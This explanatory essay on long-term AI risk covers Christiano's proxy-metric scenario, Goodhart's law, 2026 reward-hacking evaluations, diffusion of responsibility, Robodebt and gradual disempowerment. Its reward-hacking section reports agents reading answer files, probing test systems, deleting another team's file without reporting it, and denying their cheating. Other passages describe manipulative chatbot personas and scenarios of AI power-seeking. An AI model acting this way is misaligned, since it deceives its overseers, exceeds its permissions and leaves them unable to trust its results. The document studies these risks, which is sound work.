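AI could also do lasting harm without an accident at any company. Every system might score well on the measure its owners chose, while the combined effect of pursuing those measures was a society nobody wanted. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes such a catastrophe. Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought it more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

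### Christiano's proxy scenario

The scenario starts from the fact that a machine learning system tries many actions, and training reinforces the ones that score well. This requires a score that is quick and easy to obtain. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and see which ones persuade him. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the society he hopes for has no such score, so the friend has to understand the question.

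Organizations already tend to pursue what they can measure. Police, for example, can lower reported crime more easily than crime itself. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between measurable goals and other goals, because trial and error on a huge scale speeds up progress on the measurable ones much more. Today, people strongly influence the future by thinking and arguing about what they want. In his scenario, they gradually lose that influence to systems that are better at getting results but aim at measurable stand-ins, or proxies, for what people care about.

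The proxies work well at first but later stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. Companies profit at first by serving customers, and later by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces make the public feel safer, but eventually they do so by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People notice some of these problems and fix the measures. As the systems become more complicated, fixing them becomes too hard for people, so they hand that work to AI as well, which again requires a measure of success. Any country that stops handing work to AI will fall behind its rivals. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

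When English hospitals had waiting-time targets, a patient survey showed that the official waiting times were too flattering. The survey was a useful check because hospitals had little reason to manipulate it. In Christiano's scenario, some system is eventually working to improve the survey answers too, so this check would be lost.

One reader objected that organizations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. On this view, these are permanent problems of human institutions, which AI could make better or worse. Christiano agreed that AI has no necessary bias toward measurable goals, but said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning as it existed, which mostly meant trying things and doing more of what worked. He said overcoming this limit would, in a real sense, require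 solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend.

That answer is stronger than it may look, because a model can fully understand a goal and still not pursue it if its training rewarded something else. General intelligence helps with understanding, but the reader's objection holds only if it also helps with motivation.

The objection has some historical support, because people usually notice an absurd result and stop. The mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimization method to plan his own diet, and the computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to common sense. But Dantzig could read each plan before he ate anything. People have less time to notice a mistake when an AI agent acts on its own plan, and a plan tuned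 to please its readers will not contain such obvious mistakes.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that a world half run by proxies could last. He argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano, who proposed the scenario, had a median expectation that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later remark that a reader quotes in the same thread, he also wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in." He therefore does not think bad metrics alone would usually make the damage permanent. If it did become permanent, he thinks the main cause would be AI systems that seek power, which has no counterpart in the failures of hospital targets.

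### How much harm a flawed metric can do

A small calculation shows why a bad metric is not automatically a disaster. Suppose a company chooses among many options and can see only a metric M for each one, where

M = V + E.

V is the option's true value and E is the error in the metric. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), each with mean 0 and variance 1. We want the average true value of the options that score m, written E[V | M = m], where the E outside the brackets means "expected value," not the error.

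V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Among options that score m, their averages must therefore be equal, and those averages must add up to m. Hence

E[V | M = m] = m/2.

On average, a high score is half true value and half error. The variances of the two add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning option scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18, of which 1.09 is true value and 1.09 is error. With 1,000 options, the best draw is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and scores about 4.58, of which 2.29 is error.

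The metric overstates the winner's value by more than twice as much as before, so anyone who believes the score will be more disappointed. But the winner is also more than twice as good. A perfect metric would have found an option worth 1.54 in the shorter search and 3.24 in the longer one, so the company gets about 71 percent of the possible benefit in both cases. A noisier metric would lower that share but would never make a longer search harmful, so selection alone does not cause catastrophe.

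That result depends on how the error is distributed. Suppose the error is normal for 999 options in 1,000, but between a thousand and a million for the remaining one. This is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values are far more common than a bell curve allows. If any options have such an enormous error, one of them will win, and its true value will average zero, like that of a random pick. The chance that at least one of n options has such an error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so the winner's true value changes with n as follows.

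| Options searched | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

A modest search still helps, but a very thorough one finds only flaws in the metric. This is a particular concern with AI because training and automated search examine far more options than a committee can. Even so, the true value only falls back to zero, so the company has wasted its effort but its choice is no worse than a random one.

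Outcomes get worse only when the error and the true value move in opposite directions, as they do when people deliberately game the metric. Suppose each hour a worker shifts from real work to gaming lowers the true value by one unit and adds two units of error. The metric then rises by one unit with every hour of gaming, while the true value keeps falling. This happened at the English eye clinic that met its target by cancelling follow-up appointments.

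In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that pressure on a metric can go wrong. They call the bell-curve case "regressional" and the case in which other agents exploit the metric for their own ends "adversarial." These two cases need different remedies. A company can correct for the bell-curve effect by discounting high scores by half, but no fixed discount works against someone who responds to it. Christiano's scenario becomes dangerous only when the systems being measured can influence the measurement, so the practical question is whether AI agents do this.

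### Reward hacking in 2026

AI agents do engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by means that defeat its purpose, although some do it far more than others. The widest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. The tests gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

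Some of the rates below come from the tracker, and the rest come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
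| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eighty between models built with broadly similar methods, which suggests that cheating depends partly on developers' choices. Among Google's models alone, the rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Developers decide which tasks to train on, how carefully to check that those tasks cannot be gamed, and whether a model that cheats is ready for customers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, which is unlikely to be due to luck.

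Differences in ability may explain part of the spread, though. A model that cannot finish a task honestly has more occasions to cheat, and Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. The overall rates do not show whether a model cheated because it lacked skill or because its training rewarded shortcuts. Either way, Google decided to release the model. Until recently, few customers could judge that decision, because most public safety data came from the developers themselves. A company that spent money to reduce cheating had little to show for it, but it could easily advertise better scores on tests of ability.

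The tracker may change that incentive, but it is also a new metric that developers will want to do well on. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. This protects against memorized answers, but not against a model that behaves better whenever a task looks like a test.

Low rates on ordinary tasks also do not carry over to every setting. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported the results of testing five leading models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, writes that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. The institute had not prompted any model to do so. Another AI model searched the records for violations and could have missed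 some, so the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the standard instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. When Kouremetis listed the prohibited behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

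These results also matter for the ability scores, because a buyer who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' capability by more than 50%.

Reward hacking seems to be a small part of what annoys people about AI agents outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and its classifier labeled 217, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. Complaints about agents doing more than the user had asked made up 43 percent. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can report only the cheating they notice, so the 6 percent figure is weak evidence of how often reward hacking happens.

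The best models' low rates show that developers who try can reduce gaming on tasks that people can check. Christiano expected this. In his scenario, people spot and fix the early problems, and trouble comes later, when the work is too complicated for anyone to check without AI. Since both he and his critics would predict falling rates in 2026, the low rates are not evidence against him. Deciding between their views would require evidence from work whose quality people cannot easily judge, such as long research projects or policy advice, and a test that counts rule violations does not cover such work.

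### Harm that no one is responsible for

A flawed metric is easier to repair if someone is responsible for it. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for the technology. If one identifiable group built it, they classify the risk by what that group expected and intended, with categories ranging from unexpectedly large effects to deliberate use as a weapon. If there is no such group, they put the risk in a separate category called "diffusion of responsibility."

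Critch and Russell give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No company chose that outcome, and it didn't require any algorithm to malfunction. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes faster and more widespread.

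In the flash crash, a trader at any one firm could see only part of what was happening and could have switched off only that firm's programs. The students at the intercom in Darley and Latané's study, by contrast, knew that someone was in danger, and each could have left the room to get help.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) had already taken the idea to its extreme. In its story, companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and the managers soon find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that keep people in charge become slower and more expensive than their rivals, so most of them automate or close. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each firm's goal is roughly to maximize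 production in its industry, but the exact objective is encoded in opaque software that developers once tuned for productive business practices.

For years the results look excellent. Goods are cheap, workers leave with generous retirement packages, and anyone who wants to sue has trouble proving harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too much to shut them down.

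Critch tells the story three times to argue that competition leads to the same ending whoever takes each step. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. In a third, banks adapt and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, and the stricter countries then follow or decline. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person wanders off or a different person takes the lead. Fixing or closing one AI company might therefore change very little, and he thinks people would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

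The story is weakest on the firms' goals. An automated company that really served its shareholders would not destroy the air they breathe, so a critic can say that the story assumes misaligned AI and then blames the market. Critch does describe the firms' objectives as misaligned with human survival. But competition can cause serious harm even when each firm obeys its owners, as in overfished seas, where every fleet would prefer that the others stop first. Critch and Russell call this kind of risk a "tragedy of the commons." The harm can be very large, but owners who were still in control could agree on limits or vote for them. For the story to end in extinction, people must also have lost the ability to enforce an agreement, so competition probably explains the early steps better than the last ones.

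In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano describes his story as similar to Critch's and treats such an ending as unlikely. He writes that the story assumes a harder alignment problem, a society that handles AI more competently, and a worse outcome than he expects.

Critch and Russell's remedies are mostly institutional. They want regulators to test algorithms before wide use, as they test food and drugs, and companies to report their use of computing power much as they report their spending. They also propose a body that watches how automated systems interact across the economy and checks whether people could still shut them down. The flash crash suggests why someone needs that wider view, since an audit of any single trading firm might have found nothing wrong.

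In practice, blame rarely stays spread out, because people want someone to answer for a disaster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

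Thompson's test of responsibility helps explain why this is unfair. The operator's action helped cause the result, but the operator lacked the information or the time to do anything else. Punishing the operator is also bad for safety, because the organization may then see no need to change the design. Companies that put a "human in the loop" can create this situation without meaning to. If an employee has to approve several hundred AI decisions an hour, the approvals will prevent few errors, but the employee can still be blamed for the errors that get through.

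### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much simple software can enlarge a bureaucratic failure. The government used it to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year, a method known as income averaging, and treated the result as evidence of fortnightly earnings.

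Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she receives it. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, or A$500 in each. The software then treats the A$500 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on the benefit and calculates a debt. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

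In the formula M = V + E, the calculated debt was the metric (M), the real overpayment was the value (V), and the averaging mistake was the error (E). The error was largest for people with irregular work, who include many people on benefits. The software selected them because it looked for large gaps between averaged and reported income.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission into the scheme found they did so "relatively seldom," usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. Under Robodebt, the government planned to apply it to more than 850,000 cases and collect over A$1 billion. Automation removed the cost and the human judgment that had kept this bad method rare. Recipients also had to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years earlier. NASA's managers reversed the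 burden of proof in much the same way on the night before the Challenger launch.

*Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission's report calls the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" and finds that it was known from the start to conflict with social security law.

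That finding makes Robodebt an imperfect example of diffused responsibility. One government owned the program, and some officials had seen legal advice against it. It fits better under what Critch and Russell call "willful indifference," where creators allow harm as a side effect of another goal. Still, responsibility inside the government was scattered enough that nobody stopped the program. The Commission says, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, that internal legal advice seemed to rest on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income. Whether that assumption was sound "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind."

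The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report. Several inquiries examined the scheme during that time, and tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the people who knew most about the errors had no power to suspend the scheme.

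A lawsuit stopped the scheme after criticism had failed to. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the government agreed to court orders accepting that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged tax data alone. BTW Media points out that the case ended by consent, without a contested trial of the whole program, although news reports often say that the court ruled the scheme unlawful. That November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The Royal Commission that explained the failure did not begin until 2022, after the scheme had ended.

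Working out who was to blame took much longer. The Commission heard 115 witnesses and recommended in a sealed chapter that the authorities consider action against certain people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then investigated six people and gathered evidence from over 40 witnesses, more than six years after the scheme had stopped.

Robodebt involved no AI and no competition, and its central calculation was a division by 26. Stopping it still took about three years of public criticism and a lawsuit, even in a democracy with independent courts and a free press. Those correctives worked because the victims knew they had been harmed and one government could switch the program off. Someone harmed by the combined trading of hundreds of automated firms that each obeyed the law would not know whom to sue, as Amato did.

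## The view that ordinary pressures could end human control for good

Deanna Amato could challenge her Robodebt notice because Australia had independent courts, lawyers willing to take her case and a government that depended on voters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence. They call the resulting permanent loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. In their scenario, it can happen simply because companies, officials and ordinary users keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time, even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone.

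### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for whole social systems as well as for AI models. An economy or a government is aligned, in their sense, to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their labor and thinking.
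3. If AI takes over the labor and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company with more money can buy more political influence, for example, and use it to make still more money.
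6. If all of them drift together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

### Implicit alignment

The argument depends most heavily on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. About 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that has stayed remarkably stable for over a century. (The figures add up to more than 100 because one counts who buys and the other counts who gets paid.)

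A coffee drinker depends on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own reasons and have no interest in her. She gets her coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because someone needs her work. If AI did people's work, companies would no longer pay them wages. Unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

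The two figures show how much the economy depends on people, not how well it treats them. Slave economies also depended on human labor. An employer who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but decent treatment has usually required more, such as the freedom to quit, strike or vote. Implicit alignment is therefore closer to a minimum than to a guarantee of a good life, though losing that minimum could still be disastrous.

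### How AI could replace people in the economy, culture and the state

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including hiring and investment decisions. As in Critch's production web, a company that kept strict human oversight would lose to faster rivals. Developers can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also do not have to pay an AI a minimum wage.

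Some of the damage could come before AI can do people's jobs. A student who expects AI to do a job by the time she qualifies has less reason to train for it, so fewer skilled people will be able to compete with AI when it arrives. People may also get little warning from their wages. In a simple model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them.

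On this view, AI could remove a cultural limit on how harmful an idea can become. It holds that ideas and customs compete to spread from person to person, some by helping their followers and some by exploiting them, but that a custom that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to content could keep a ruinous idea going without human followers.

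An early example of AI preserving a cultural pattern is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people who were fascinated by Sydney did most of the spreading, so the case is weak evidence that a pattern could thrive without human interest.

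Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They built public schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. "Rentier states," which are funded by sources such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would behave the same way.

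A state could also automate its police and army. Human soldiers can refuse an order, and a ruler who badly mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. Automation would weaken both restraints, and a small group could also use this to seize power. With good enough surveillance, a government might stop a protest before it had any effect.

### Why one system might not rescue another

These systems can sometimes keep each other in check, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, which offers some hope, but they acted late and under pressure from voters they could not ignore.

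Fixing the problem in the economy can also move it to the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households keep their spending power, but they now rely on the state for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. Their welfare then depends on the state continuing to care what they want.

In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that discussions of the problem often turn into a shell game. When he raises lost wages, people answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state might stop listening, they say that democratic values will prevent it, and when he raises culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each assumes that some other system still depends on people. A reader of the essay compared this to the bystander effect, because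 each specialist expects another field to deal with the problem.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

A household can grow richer and still lose much of its say in what the economy produces if its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose its savings grow by 5 percent a year while total wealth grows by 30 percent. After ten years the household is 63 percent richer (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), but its share of total wealth is only 12 percent of what it was ((1.05/1.30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12).

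Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stopped serving customers who could no longer pay. Entertainment might be almost free while food became unaffordable. A shrinking human share of the economy would not be enough to cause this, because a tiny fraction of an enormous economy could still feed everyone. The price of necessities would also have to rise faster than people's incomes, or the state would have to stop protecting what they owned. The case for absolute disempowerment is therefore weaker than the case for relative disempowerment, and the claim that people might not survive depends on the absolute case.

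### Familiar pressures and a claimed break with the past

Most of the mechanism is familiar. Companies have long competed by cutting labor costs, officials have delegated decisions they did not fully understand, and industries have lobbied for rules that suited them. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI could break with history by removing governments' need for people to run them. Past governments seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they all needed people to keep them running. People therefore kept some influence, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

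"Eventually" here can mean after generations of suffering, since slavery in the Americas lasted for more than three centuries. Dependence also protected some people much better than others. Rulers have killed or expelled groups whose labor they thought they could do without, which fits the argument well.

Modern welfare states are better evidence against this view. In the discussion of *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reader asked why rich economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another reader replied that people who do contribute care about those who don't, starting with their own relatives. That is surely part of the explanation, but today the people who care also work, pay taxes and vote, so governments have practical reasons to listen to them. If nobody's labor mattered, everyone except owners and officials would depend on how much those two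 groups cared about them.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that there is much control to lose. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and he sees no real argument that AIs would collude against them. He is right that nobody has ever steered a whole economy or culture. But the argument he is criticizing requires only that institutions once needed people and later do not, even if nobody was ever in charge and no AIs collude.

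### What 1.5 million conversations show

Nobody has measured a society's loss of influence to AI, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something smaller by analyzing 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

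The researchers studied what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, or in which users let it make their moral judgments or personal decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

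Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Out of 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

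Actual harm was harder to detect. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me." These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never return to the conversation to say so.

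Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. A different mix of people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, but the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

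None of this measures a loss of control over society. Someone who lets Claude write a breakup message may have given up something important, but her wages, property and vote are unaffected. A worker could also lose a job to AI without having a harmful conversation with one. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the problem they measured. They suggest, though their data do not test it, that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams defer too much, important work will increasingly express values that nobody holds.

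### Could people keep their influence without working?

The most detailed rebuttal, a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, starts with ownership. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to whoever owns the AI and other capital, and by default the owners are people. The 60 percent of GDP that now pays for labor would go to these owners instead of to workers. On this view, the economic argument shows that a few people could end up with nearly all the power, which is alarming but different from humanity as a whole losing it.

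The accounting is correct. In the household example, the missing share of wealth belongs to a person, unless the law allows AI systems to own property or owners lose control of what they own.

Kulveit argued in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people find it hard to own the right assets when technology changes quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of English landed aristocrats who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But those aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example supports the rebuttal's prediction of concentrated power at least as well as Kulveit's own prediction.

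A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. The commenter suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and other regulation, so regulation rather than misaligned AI could keep people from owning the right assets.

Kulveit's better reply is that owners can keep a title and lose the power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another reader objected that English kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. If AI had to win that kind of struggle, the result would look more like a takeover than a gradual loss. The example shows that formal ownership can outlast real control,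 but also that people who are losing control tend to notice and fight.

Taxation would spread the gains more widely. The rebuttal suggests that governments could tax AI income at more than 50 percent, give every citizen a stake, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have their own income and would not need a new handout every year. Kulveit replied that both taxes and property rights depend on the state to enforce them. As the rebuttal points out, that is already true. But a government that wanted to cancel the scheme would have less to fear from citizens who could no longer strike or withhold taxes on their wages.

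Voting has the same weakness, because it works only while officials obey the result. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people to work and to defend the country, and there has never been a democracy that did not need its citizens at all.

### Would loyal AI advisers help?

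The argument is least convincing when applied to people who already have power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If developers had solved AI alignment, those leaders could have truthful AI advisers far more capable than any human. The advisers would warn them if they were losing control, and a few dozen people who deal with each other repeatedly should be able to agree on limits. The rebuttal includes a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

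Kulveit expects a government's AI to be loyal to the government as an institution, with officials reduced to approving what the AI proposes. If the AI served the president personally, he argues, the country would be moving from a republic toward a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. The rebuttal is that officials would presumably see their loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit explains in his reply how officials could become figureheads, but not why they would be unable to reverse course after a clear warning.

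A warning may not be enough if each side expects its rivals to continue, as in overfishing. AI advisers could solve this only if agreements get easier to reach when every party has a more capable negotiator. AI could help governments find a deal, but they would also have to trust each other's AI, and a country may refuse to let a foreign system inspect its own systems.

Truthful advisers might also be hard to sell. In the rebuttal's best case for gradual disempowerment, people prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and companies stop offering anything else. A study by Sharma and colleagues gives this some support. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgment, but they were less happy when they already regretted what they had done.

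But developers do not have to train on those ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score an assistant's answers during training, using prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment. The model's scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged doing so.

The dispute is partly about the word "aligned." Kulveit agrees that the danger mostly disappears if the word means that AI serves humanity as a whole, but he has in mind AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts in a way that is not terrible. According to the rebuttal, AI probably could not remain mildly misaligned for long. A fairly well-aligned AI would help researchers fix the remaining problems, and a badly misaligned one might sabotage their work, though sabotage is a different and more familiar danger. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible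 between these two cases, when AI obeys well enough for people to keep using it but does not reliably look after their interests.

### Does the loss have to be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue that people could lose influence, but they also give a reason the loss might last. People have won back influence by striking, rebelling or refusing orders, which all work because institutions need people's cooperation. If AI ran both the economy and the army, the change that took away people's influence would also remove their means of recovering it.

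That reasoning applies near the end of the process, when AI does almost everything. It applies much less to the earlier years, when people still have leverage and can see what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues show how the loss of human control could become permanent, but they don't show that it would. Their summary says that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent," yet they list the tipping points beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as a question for future research.

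The rebuttal is that a slow problem would give people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The concept is also still loosely defined, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, as Kulveit and colleagues quote it, is that harms from AI build up and weaken society "until a triggering event results in irreversible collapse." The scenario Kulveit and colleagues propose is also permanent, but nothing has to collapse, and factories and elections could carry on as usual. A warning sign of Kasirzadeh's scenario would be cyberattacks or financial shocks doing more and more damage as society becomes less resilient. In their scenario,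 the sign could instead be that output keeps growing while people have less and less say in it.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show with a formal model that humans could lose control permanently. Policy myopia is the tendency to put visible crises ahead of less visible long-term risks. Sahoo argues that future AI systems competing for attention would amplify each crisis and push governments to react quickly. Human deliberation would then look slow and expensive, so officials would delegate more decisions to AI. Experts in prevention would move to emergency work or leave, until nobody had the knowledge to challenge the AI's decisions. The systems would keep the values built into them even after people's values had changed.

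The central equation, with one symbol simplified, is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ).

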